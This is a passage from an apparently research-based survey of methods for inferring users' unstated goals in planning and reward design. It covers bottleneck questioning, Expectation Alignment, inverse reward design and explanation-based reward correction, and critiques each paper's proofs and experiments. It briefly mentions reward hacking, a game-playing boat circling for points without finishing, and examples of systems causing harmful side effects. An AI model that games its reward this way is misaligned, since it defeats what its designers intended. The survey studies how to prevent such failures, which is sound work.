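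The method uses MDPs and looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every successful route to the goal must pass through. Tulli and colleagues assume that the user's unstated wishes are among the bottlenecks in the user's model. The river crossing is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the system's, which includes the metro. The system therefore has to find a route that includes the crossing or ask the tourist whether it matters.

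The system starts with a set of models that the user might have. This set can be infinite, because bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are, so many models share the same bottlenecks. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the system imposes a large penalty for passing through it and then plans a route to the goal. If the best route still has a positive value, the state is avoidable. The system collects the bottlenecks from all the models and works out which combinations it can include in a single policy.

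Choosing the questions is a planning problem too. Each question carries a high penalty, and the system looks for the strategy with the lowest expected penalty, assuming that yes and no are equally likely answers. It first asks about the bottlenecks that it can't reach. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, essentially because the system would have to settle those questions eventually.

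Tulli and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds with simulated users. On four-by-four grids, it needed 2 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments and saved none in the fourth. But part of the preparation alone took more than five minutes on the larger grids, which is slow for such a small problem. They plan to run studies with people.

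The two methods find different kinds of wishes. In the tea example, looking for bottlenecks would identify the water, since every way of making tea in the user's model uses it. It would miss the good leaves, because the user knows that tea can be made without them. The ladder plan provides strong evidence about the leaves but almost none about the water. A system that used both kinds of evidence would probably ask better questions than one that used either method alone, though it would still need the user's plan.

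### Avoiding the question

Changing the robot's surroundings can prevent misunderstood goals as well as puzzling plans. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who asks a robot to water plants that sit under heat lamps. The user expects the robot to use a watering can and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants with the hose, the hot lamps shatter, and the greenhouse catches fire. Moving the hose out of reach or covering the lamps could have prevented the fire.

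Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the facts that differ between the final state the user expects and the one the robot achieves. Even with M^H, the robot may be unable to determine which plan the user has in mind, so the method calculates the largest and smallest possible differences over all pairs of plans. It then searches for the cheapest set of changes to the environment that brings both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest possible difference is zero, the user will get the final state they expected.

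This spares the user from answering questions or suggesting a plan. However, the largest difference may come from a plan that nobody would expect, so the designer may make more changes than necessary. The measure also counts every fact equally. A hose left on the floor adds as much to the divergence as a broken lamp, so a designer who wants to prevent fires would have to give the lamp more weight.

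## What if no reward function is right in both the person's model and the machine's?

Writing a reward function takes more thought than stating a goal, because it has to rank everything the robot might do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the reward function, like the stated goal in their other paper, as evidence of what the user expected to happen. If the user is wrong about the robot, a reward function that seems to produce the right outcome can produce a different one. For example, a user who doesn't know that a robot can ride a moving walkway has no reason to penalize anything along it.

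### Expectations as frequencies

The paper describes expectations in terms of how often the robot visits each state. The occupancy frequency of a state s under a policy π is the expected number of steps the robot spends there, with later steps counting for less:

x^π(s) = Σ γ^t · P(the robot is in s at step t)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a robot starts in the hallway, moves to the kitchen after one step and stays there. The hallway's frequency is 1, and the kitchen's is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Frequencies defined this way always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The paper's frequencies range from 0 to 1, which requires dividing by this total, but dividing doesn't change whether a frequency is zero. Multiplying the frequency of each state and action by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy.

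An expectation is a triple ⟨S_e, O, k⟩ of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number. For example, ⟨{kitchen}, >, 0⟩ means that the robot should visit the kitchen at some point, and ⟨{nursery}, =, 0⟩ means that it should never enter the nursery. The set E^H contains all the user's expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that people have such numbers in their heads. They explain that users don't simply list the whole set because it could be very long, while a reward function may fit into a few lines of code, and because users would still leave out anything they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

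Let D^R and D^H be the robot model and the human mental model without their rewards. A planning function, P^H, gives the policies that the user thinks the robot might choose for a given reward. The main definitions are then:

- A reward function R is *human-sufficient* if every policy in P^H(⟨D^H, R⟩) satisfies every expectation in D^H.
- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for ⟨D^R, R⟩ fails at least one expectation in D^R.
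- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it satisfies every expectation in D^R.

The condition for an expectation-aligned policy doesn't depend on the reward. A robot that follows this definition uses the reward to work out what the user expected, then tries to satisfy those expectations even if another policy would get more reward. If no policy can satisfy them, the robot should detect this.

### Two switches

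The paper's central example has three states. A robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act after reaching either. The supervisor wants the robot to end up in the safe state, but thinks the left switch leads there when the right one does.

| Switch with the higher reward | What happens in the supervisor's model | What happens in the robot model |
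|---|---|---|
| Left | the robot ends up safe | the robot ends up unsafe |
| Right | the robot ends up unsafe | the robot ends up safe |
| Neither | it could end up in either state | it could end up in either state |

The supervisor will accept a higher reward for the left switch, but that reward produces the wrong result. A higher reward for the right switch would produce the correct result, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake. If the rewards are equal, the supervisor might be satisfied, assuming that the robot will press the left switch, but the robot could actually press it and end up unsafe.

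This proves the paper's first theorem, which states that for some pairs of models and expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for one "true" reward function that holds in both models. The expectations stay the same in both models, since the supervisor wants the safe state whichever switch leads to it.

### Rewarding the outcome

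The example works only because the supervisor has to reward the choice of switch. In the paper's formalism, the robot earns R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, so it earns nothing in an end state where it can't act. But according to a footnote, the formal definitions leave out limits on which actions are available. Without such limits, the robot can wait in an end state, and the supervisor can give it 1 for every step it spends in the safe end state and 0 for everything else. The supervisor will expect the robot to press the left switch and it will press the right one, but the same reward is correct in both models. A reward that also depends on the next state, R(s, a, s′), would be correct in both models without any waiting.

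This solution works whenever the user wants the robot to reach one goal and avoid certain states, and both models contain a policy that can reach the goal with no risk of entering those states. The reward function then gives 1 at the goal and a penalty in the forbidden states that is large enough to outweigh anything the robot could gain by taking a risk. That function is right in both models, however much they differ in other ways.

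*Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, assigns rewards only to states and sketches a different proof. In that proof, the user would need to reward one group of states in the user's model and another in the robot's, because in each model the wrong group leads to a state the robot should avoid. A large penalty on that state would solve this problem too.

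A version of the theorem still holds for rewards on states. Suppose a user wants a robot to inspect both the kitchen and the office. The user believes the robot will enter the kitchen first and can then go through a one-way door into the office. In fact, it enters the office first, and the door leads from there to the kitchen. The office needs the higher reward in the user's model, because otherwise the robot has no reason to leave the kitchen. But the kitchen needs the higher reward in the robot's model, so no pair of rewards works in both.

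Even in this case, a reward function can be right in both models if the state records which rooms the robot has already inspected, because the user can then reward it for having inspected both. *Expectation Alignment* recommends such records for users who want the robot to visit places in a particular order. Whether one reward can serve both models therefore depends on what the reward can refer to, and the theorem is much less general than the paper's conclusion about "true" rewards suggests.

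The practical warning is sound, though, because people often reward the route they expect as well as the result. Research on learning rewards from demonstrations supports this warning. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) argues that a robot should not learn rewards for particular actions, because how good an action is depends on what it leads to. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a simulated robot learned to cross a maze, which the researchers then altered. With a reward that depended only on states, the robot consistently reached the goal. A reward that also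 depended on actions encouraged it to take the old path, which was now blocked.

### Inverse reward design

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their theorem rules out inverse reward design, the best-known method for dealing with badly chosen rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight in, because her reward function doesn't penalize driving into it.

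Their solution is to treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, made in a particular environment. She probably chose it because it led to good behaviour there. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, with weights w. If φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows Alice's reward in the training environment, the probability that w represents what she wants is

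P(w | Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) · e^(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's prior belief, β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the rewards she could have chosen. Because the training maps contain no lava, the weight on lava affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). The robot's belief about lava therefore stays exactly as it was before it saw her reward, and it knows that her silence on the subject tells it nothing.

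Z(w) is hard to calculate because the robot has to plan for every reward that Alice might have written. One approximation uses a sample of possible rewards instead. Another applies inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃.

The robot then draws several sets of weights from the distribution and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. If any sampled set makes lava very bad, the robot goes around it. On simulated maps where 5 per cent of the cells were lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognize only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The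 other robot had a harder inference problem, because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on terrain already sorted into classes.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key, and acknowledge that the method can't work well if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the true one.

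*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats these rewards as observations and combines them. This makes the designer's work easier but still assumes that they all reflect one true reward, an assumption Mechergui and Sreedharan reject.

The theorem doesn't rule out inverse reward design as firmly as claimed. It shows that no reward is both acceptable to the supervisor and right in the robot model, but inverse reward design doesn't require the supervisor to accept the reward it infers. The method also keeps a distribution over many rewards, and already distinguishes the environment the designer had in mind from the one the robot is in. If D^H is the environment the designer had in mind, the method can be applied to the two switches.

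Suppose the possible rewards cover both the switches and the end states. In the supervisor's model, pressing the left switch and reaching the safe state always go together, so the robot can't tell which of them the supervisor values. In the robot's model, the left switch doesn't lead to the safe state, and planning for the worst case gives no clear answer. But if the robot considers only rewards on end states, it will infer that the supervisor probably prefers the safe one, and press the right switch. Expectation alignment solves the example by making the same assumption, that people care about states and not about the actions that lead to them. It also attributes the difference between the two environments to the user's false beliefs about the robot.

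### Side effects

Driving into lava is a negative side effect, harm that results because the reward leaves out something important. Researchers distinguish this from reward hacking, where the robot finds an unintended way to collect the reward, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

Much of the work on side effects assumes that the stated reward is correct but omits some limits on what the robot may change, such as a rule against breaking vases. Some methods have the robot change as little as possible, and others have it ask the user what it may change. *Expectation Alignment* can express these unstated limits by setting the frequency of the forbidden states to zero. It also suggests that users may leave the limits out because they believe the robot could never reach those states.

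Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh published one of the methods for asking in 2018, which chooses questions by minimax regret. A policy's regret is how much worse it is than the best policy for what the user actually wants. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest regret in the worst case. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares this standard with maximin, which selects the policy with the highest reward in the worst case, much like the planner for the lava maps. Maximin policies took much less time to compute, but their true regret was considerably higher.

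### Asking about conflicts

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* handles two kinds of wishes: states the robot must visit and states it must avoid. It assumes that the robot knows D^H and that the user considered every policy that would be optimal in D^H. So the user can't require the robot to avoid a state that any of these policies visits, or to visit a state that any of them misses. Otherwise, they would have chosen another reward.

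The robot looks for possible goals and forbidden states by testing each state with linear programs, problems in which a solver maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. It checks whether any policy that is optimal in the human's mental model visits the state, and whether any such policy avoids it. States that no optimal policy visits go into the set of possibly forbidden states, Ŝ^F, and states that every optimal policy visits go into the set of possible goals, Ŝ^G. The robot can't identify these states from high or low rewards alone, because people also use rewards to steer a robot along a route, and they don't bother to reward or penalize what they consider inevitable or impossible.

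Suppose a robot is in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the user gives it a reward for being in the bottom right corner. The user believes the bottom row is clear, so the only optimal policy in their model goes straight along it. Ŝ^G contains the three cells of the bottom row, and Ŝ^F contains the six cells above. But a crate blocks the middle of the bottom row. The robot can't visit that cell, and to get around it, it has to enter cells the user may want it to avoid.

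To find such conflicts, the robot solves another linear program in its own model. Every state in the two sets gets a variable d ≥ 0, which measures how far the policy departs from the supposed wish. The program minimizes the sum of these variables, subject to

x(s) − d(s) = 0 for every s in Ŝ^F

x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 for every s in Ŝ^G

If all the variables are zero, the robot has found its policy. Otherwise, it asks the person about the states whose variables are positive, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this cell?" If the person says yes, the robot adds the answer as a fixed constraint. If the person says no, it drops the state from the set. The robot then solves the program again, and gives up if no policy satisfies the fixed constraints.

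The constraint for goals can't be right as printed. Neither x(s) nor d(s) can be negative, so their sum is always at least 0, and a robot that never left its starting cell would satisfy every constraint without asking anything. The constraint for goals that the user has confirmed has the same problem. Both constraints need a small positive threshold in place of 0. The experiments must have used a threshold like this, since their robots did ask questions.

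The size of the threshold matters. With γ = 0.9, passing once through a cell 30 steps away gives it a frequency of only 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.1 this wouldn't count as a visit. A low threshold also lets the robot do very little for a goal, because the linear program allows policies that choose actions at random. In the crate example, always going around the crate has a penalty of about 2.5, mostly for time spent in three cells that might be forbidden. But with a threshold of 0.1, the robot can meet the requirement for the corner by going around with a probability of only about 1.5 per cent and otherwise staying put. The penalty is then about 0.14, so the program selects this policy. The robot would ask sensible questions about the three cells and the blocked one, but its plan would almost never reach the corner.

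This happens because the program adds up time in doubtful states rather than counting questions. It also leaves out the user's reward, so once no conflicts are left, any policy that meets the threshold is acceptable, even if the robot takes far longer than necessary or reaches the goal only occasionally. The expectation is just as weak, because "more than zero" allows a small chance of success. A designer would probably want to add a final step where the robot picks the quickest or most reliable acceptable policy.

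An appendix extends the method to users who don't always identify the best policy. The likelihood that a user expects a policy is then proportional to e^(β·V), where V is the policy's value, and the robot considers every policy above a chosen likelihood. The robot can rule out much less, because a state may be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it and may be a goal if at least one visits it. A cell on one plausible route but not on another could be either, so the robot has to ask about it.

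### Five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. In every problem, the user wanted the robot to reach one goal and avoid some randomly chosen cells. A program answered the questions by looking up the true answers. The table gives the averages for the largest grids, along with the number of expectations that a modified version of inverse reward design violated.

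| Domain | What the user may be wrong about | Grid | Questions | Time | Violations by the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | whether there is a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | the obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 s | 6 |
| Four Rooms | which doors the robot may use | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 s | 1 |
| Puddle | where the different kinds of terrain are | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 s | 1.3 |
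| Maze | which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.42 |

Across all 20 combinations of domain and size, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and the average time was always under four minutes. The paper compares the number of questions with the number of states, and the highest average is only about 12 per cent of the 121 cells in its grid. Larger grids didn't always need more questions. In Puddle, the average fell from 5 on a seven-by-seven grid to 2.44 on the largest, presumably because the number of questions depends on how many of the user's mistakes affect the robot's route.

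The paper says that the researchers used five random problems for each size, and the average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2. Twelve of the 20 averages, including all five in the table, aren't multiples of 0.2, so they must come from some other number of runs, which the paper doesn't give. If the researchers left out problems that the algorithm failed to finish, the results would look better than they should.

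The comparison with inverse reward design is not a fair test of that method, because the modified version leaves out the probability distribution, which is central to the original, and the worst-case planning that relies on it. The modified version gives every state in Ŝ^G a high reward and every state in Ŝ^F a negative one, then follows the best policy for those rewards. It averaged between 0.9 and 6 violated expectations. This baseline uses the same two sets as the new algorithm but can't ask about them, so the result mainly shows that asking helps.

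Mechergui and Sreedharan justify the comparison by saying that inverse reward design doesn't support asking the user questions. But the 2017 paper had already proposed asking questions as the next step, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the system as querying the user about states with high uncertainty. A better baseline would have kept the distribution and asked as many questions as the new algorithm did.

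The experiments don't test the theorem either. For simplicity, they used rewards on states, and each problem had a single goal. Whenever both models allowed the robot to reach that goal safely, a reward of 1 at the goal and a large penalty on the forbidden cells would have been right in both. The baseline failed because nobody told it which cells were really forbidden, not because no suitable reward existed.

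The rival method for asking questions, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, didn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes. It spent most of its time calculating policies that could turn out to be best, and the number of these grows exponentially. The researchers had marked every feature of the environment as unknown, which maximizes the possibilities to consider. The new algorithm is much faster in this setting, but the experiment doesn't show which method would ask fewer or better questions on problems that both could solve. Regret-based methods can also save time. The 2012 paper on regret points out that one of its ways of choosing questions uses minimax regret only to decide when to stop, so the system could calculate it just once every few questions.

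### When the robot is wrong about the user

The paper says that its method is guaranteed never to violate the user's expectations, but this depends on the robot knowing D^H exactly. Suppose the user of the three-by-three grid wants the robot to stay out of the centre cell, where the floor is wet. If the robot wrongly thinks that the user knows about the crate, it will assume that they expect it to go around, through the centre. It will then conclude that the centre can't be forbidden, and drive through without asking. In the tests, the researchers created D^H by slightly changing the robot's model, then gave D^H to the algorithm.

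Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that they assume the models and planning functions are known. They suggest that a robot could first learn what the user believes, for example with Gong and Zhang's 2020 method for learning rewards from people with biased beliefs about the environment. Any errors in the learned beliefs would carry over into the two sets of states, and their method cannot represent this uncertainty.

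The method also assumes that the user's reward would work in D^H, the world as the user imagines it. The paper cites a 2023 study by Serena Booth and others as evidence that people often choose bad rewards, even when there is no bug in the code. If some of those rewards would fail even in D^H, they are not human-sufficient, and the reasoning behind Ŝ^F and Ŝ^G doesn't apply to them.

Asking about states is easier in a grid than elsewhere, because a user can point to a cell and say whether the robot should avoid it. In a household task, a state might specify the position of every object in the room, so the method would have to group states into something a person could judge, such as "any state where the vase is broken". The paper notes that other forms of expectation might be more natural for users and make the questions more effective, but leaves this to future work.

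### Later work

There has been little direct follow-up. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists nothing by Mechergui after the two alignment papers of 2024. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites *Expectation Alignment*, but it aims to correct the reward function and still uses it as the robot's objective.

The closest successor is the bottleneck method by Tulli and colleagues, which doesn't require exact knowledge of the user's beliefs and, unlike the linear program in *Expectation Alignment*, minimizes the expected number of questions. On six-by-six grids, it needed 3.2 to 4.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 7.7 for asking about every bottleneck. Where the paper gives a significance level for these differences, they were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

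Bottlenecks are a narrower category than the states in Ŝ^G because they must lie on every successful route, not just every optimal one. In the crate example, the user knows that the robot could go around the middle of the bottom row if it had to, so that cell isn't a bottleneck and the robot wouldn't ask a pointless question about it. But the method considers only places that the user might want the robot to visit, so the robot wouldn't ask about the wet floor either.

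## Can explanations expose a wrong objective?

The methods for finding missing goals and unstated expectations ask the user about facts or states the robot selects. A person may also be able to find the fault themselves if the system shows enough of its reasoning. Several frameworks let people respond to an explanation by suggesting an alternative or rejecting the reason. The system then uses the response to change its plan or objective, without anyone having to write down M^H in advance.

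### "Why not this?"

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) treats explanation as a negotiation. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another. The system turns the question into a constraint, looks for a plan that satisfies it, and shows that plan beside the original. The user can accept either plan or ask another question.

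In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. In the original plan, Tom prepares both shelves and Jerry moves both pallets, which takes 20.0 minutes. Tom passes the pallet at shelf 6 early on, so the user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up then. The system adds a fluent to the model, "Tom has loaded this pallet at shelf 6", and makes it part of the goal. In the new plan, Tom prepares both shelves, goes back for the pallet and delivers it. Only one robot fits at a shelf, so Jerry has to wait for Tom to clear shelf 6, and the plan takes 23.5 minutes.

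If the user cares only about time, the comparison supports the original plan. But if they prefer the slower plan because Jerry's motor is wearing out, the question has revealed that the objective left out something that matters to them. The system doesn't learn this, and the next day the planner will go back to minimizing time, because the constraint applies only to the current problem. Krarup and colleagues point out that the same constraint may not produce a satisfactory plan from a different starting state or for a different goal.

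This method, called model restriction, adds a constraint φ to M^R, so that every plan for the restricted model M^R × φ is also a plan for M^R. Model reconciliation corrects M^H until the robot's plan looks optimal in that model, whereas model restriction temporarily narrows M^R and leaves the user to draw their own conclusions. The system needs only a shared vocabulary, not an estimate of M^H or an optimal planner. However, it can't tell whether the user was convinced or just gave up.

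If the user asks why the Fetch robot tucks its arm, the system forbids tucking and looks for another plan. It finds none because the robot can't move without tucking its arm. Model reconciliation would give the user that reason, but model restriction only shows that the search failed. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to future work.

A constraint, like a goal, can misstate what the user wants. If the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds this step but never uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which the suggested action has to contribute to the goal. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom prepares shelf 4, puts a pallet on it and picks the pallet up again, so the extra step is still pointless.

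The method is fast enough for a conversation. The planner found a plan for all but 86 of 840 problems with randomly generated questions within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. The median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds for every original problem. Some questions led to better plans, in one case reducing the duration from 256 to 171, so a puzzling plan can result from a poor search as well as a wrong objective.

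### What people asked, and what they thought of the answers

To find out what people want to know about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants animations of three planning problems. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The researchers classified 151 as asking why the plan did one thing rather than another, counting "why is this action used?" as a contrast with not using it. The participants had already read detailed descriptions of the problems, and people who don't know what is going on may ask other kinds of questions. In a 2018 study of the video game StarCraft by Sean Penney and others, more than 70 per cent of the questions were "what" questions.

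In a second study, 20 people in two groups used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Both groups could ask questions and see the new plans, but only one saw the differences highlighted and the costs compared.

| Group | Questions per person | Time spent | Median satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlighted comparison | 5.1 | 24.2 min | 4 ("somewhat agree") |
| Without it | 3.7 | 21.1 min | 3 ("neutral") |

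The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", but interprets the results as if it ran the other way. The reported p-value, about 0.0000001, is also too small for a comparison of 20 people's scores. It is consistent with a test that treated every answer as independent, which overstates the evidence.

People in the study liked the highlighting. Both groups could ask questions, so the study doesn't show whether asking them helped. Nobody had to find a fault in the objective, either. Some participants wanted the system to explain its choices as well as give an alternative plan.

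### Estimating what the user values

A user's alternative can also be evidence of what they think the system is trying to achieve. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate the weights the user gives to different parts of the reward. The paper deals with partially observable MDPs, in which the system can't see the true state and has to plan using probabilities.

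The method needs just one action from the user. Let w_R be the system's weights, w_U the estimate of the user's, and Q(a, w) the expected total reward for taking action a now, calculated with weights w. The system looks for the weights that

minimize ‖w_U − w_R‖₁, subject to Q(user's action, w_U) ≥ Q(system's action, w_U)

The distance is the sum of the changes to the individual weights, none of which may be negative. The system therefore finds the smallest total change to the weights that would make the user's choice at least as good as its own.

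In the paper's example, a company has two people who repair heating and cooling systems at three locations. A fault that lasts too long carries a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. All three locations have faults, and the system sends both people to location 1. The user would send one of them to location 2. The method estimates that the user gives the penalty at location 1 a weight of 0.68 instead of 1, and it hardly changes the other weights. The system can then tell the user that they seem to give this penalty about 70 per cent of the weight the algorithm gives it.

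This is a proof of concept with one example and no participants. With a weight of 0.68, a fault at location 1 is still worth 170, more than a fault elsewhere. A user who thought all three locations mattered equally would have a weight of 0.5 and could well have suggested the same action. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights fit one choice and that their estimate can be poor when the user's weights are far from the system's.

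The method also assumes that the disagreement is about values. In the model, a repair can fail, so sending two people makes success more likely. A user who thinks one person always succeeds would see no point in sending two, however much they cared about location 1. The system would then correct the user's priorities instead of their mistaken belief about repairs.

Kraske and colleagues use the estimate to explain the system's objective to the user, but note that it could also be used to change the system's weights. The calculation is the same either way. It shows a disagreement about the objective but not who is right, so the user still has to decide.

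### Right behaviour for the wrong reason

These methods start when a user objects to what the system does. They can't help if the system does the right thing for the wrong reason, because the user sees nothing to object to.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns a reward function from records of human driving. The drivers always stop for people walking dogs, and the records contain no dogs on their own. At least four rules fit this behaviour: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs (the intended rule), and stop for any object. If the car learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it will behave correctly in every recorded situation but may run over a stray dog.

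More records from the same streets won't help if they contain no stray dogs either. Nor will feedback on the car's behaviour in those situations, because it behaves correctly. But the car would stop for a different reason under each rule, and a person can reject the reason even when they approve of stopping.

In the method, a tester picks a situation from the records and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car gives the reward and a number for each feature of the situation, which indicates how much that feature contributes. If the tester rejects the explanation, they can supply the correct numbers or compare the explanation with one from another reward function that fits the records. The car then updates its beliefs:

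P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R)

Here R is a possible reward function, D is the set of ranked driving records and C is the tester's feedback. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, P(C | R) is zero if R's explanations don't fit the feedback. The process repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

The test uses a situation from the records, so the tester doesn't have to think of a stray dog. But they do have to notice that "dog" has too little weight by itself. In a 2024 version of the example, the car gives a weight of 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. It is hard to see why 0.15 is too low without imagining a dog with nobody beside it.

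### Feedback on reasons in five test domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, each with training data that hid information the system needed. The table gives the average reward in new situations when the tester chose between pairs of explanations. Gradients show how much the reward would rise or fall if a feature increased, while saliency maps show only the size of the change.

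| Domain | Problem with the training data | No feedback on explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | dogs are always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | there is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | roads with good phone signal tend to have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
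| CoinRush | coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradients, the system came close to the best possible reward in four of the five domains. Extra training data could not replace feedback on explanations. Without that feedback, accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples, such as driving records, for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the more complex ones.

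The DogWalk result for saliency maps shows how a partial explanation can do harm. The maps correctly identified dogs as important but didn't show whether the car should stop for them or seek them out. The car did much worse with this feedback than with none. In WaterWorld, where the system only had to learn which feature mattered, the same kind of explanation worked perfectly.

Mahmud and colleagues report no study with people, and their analysis assumes all the feedback is correct. They prove that when the reward function is a weighted sum, a single correct gradient explanation from the tester can reveal all of it, because the gradient is the list of weights. But a tester who could write that explanation could also have written the reward. It is more realistic to ask the tester to choose between two explanations. Under idealized assumptions, each choice halves the set of possible rewards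 on average, so ten choices would rule out 99.9 per cent of it. But the experiments used 64 choices for the simpler rewards and 256 for the others, which is a lot to ask of a person.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same researchers, generalizes the method. A critic, either a person or a program, accepts or rejects both the behaviour and the explanation, and the system learns from both judgements. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on the 2023 results. It leaves to future work formal guarantees that allow for an inaccurate critic.

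Judging both behaviour and reasons also helps avoid the opposite mistake, which is to change a system's reasons when only its behaviour is wrong. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns moral reasons from a judge's feedback. A judge who looks only at behaviour may change the agent's reasons even though it acted on the one the judge intended. If the car has learned that it should stop for dogs but brakes too late, it needs better brakes or planning, and a new reward function could make things worse.

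### Does the explanation match the decision?

Rejecting a bad reason is useful only if the system acts on that reason. The gradients in the car example come from the learned reward function, so they are accurate for that situation. An explanation in words is not guaranteed to match the reward function. If the car's explanation were that it stops for dogs, but its reward function did not account for them, the tester would approve the wrong objective.

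*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers during training. Suppose the explanation is that a reward model scored one answer higher than another because it sounds more confident. The method makes the lower-scoring answer sound more confident and the higher-scoring one less so, then runs the reward model on both again. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation passes. The researchers use the results to train a model to write better explanations.

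This is much stronger evidence than a plausible sentence, but an edit can change more than one thing. An answer edited to sound more confident may also be shorter, and the reward model may be responding to the length. The test also doesn't show whether confidence should matter, which a person has to judge.

Another approach, from *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), explains a language model's bad answer by looking for the training comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. The explanation can be inaccurate if even the closest comparison is very different from the answer. Since the method starts with an answer that someone already dislikes, it would not expose a wrong objective in a car that has only ever stopped when it should.

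### Can people judge the explanation?

A person may not be able to work out the objective even from an accurate explanation. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) proposes showing users how the reward changes when the behaviour does. For example, a user sees that a car earns a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for an alternative route, and forms a hypothesis about why. Many hypotheses could fit that one comparison. The reward might favour short routes, smooth steering or staying in lane.

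*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With the best kind, they were right 53 per cent of the time. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and most of their ratings of the explanations were unrelated to accuracy. The study had only four questions about each kind of explanation and no attention checks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat the satisfaction scores from the warehouse study as evidence of understanding, and they cast doubt on the assumption that a tester will reliably reject the car's wrong reason.

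People may do better if the system says what it is unsure about and asks them to show it what to do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

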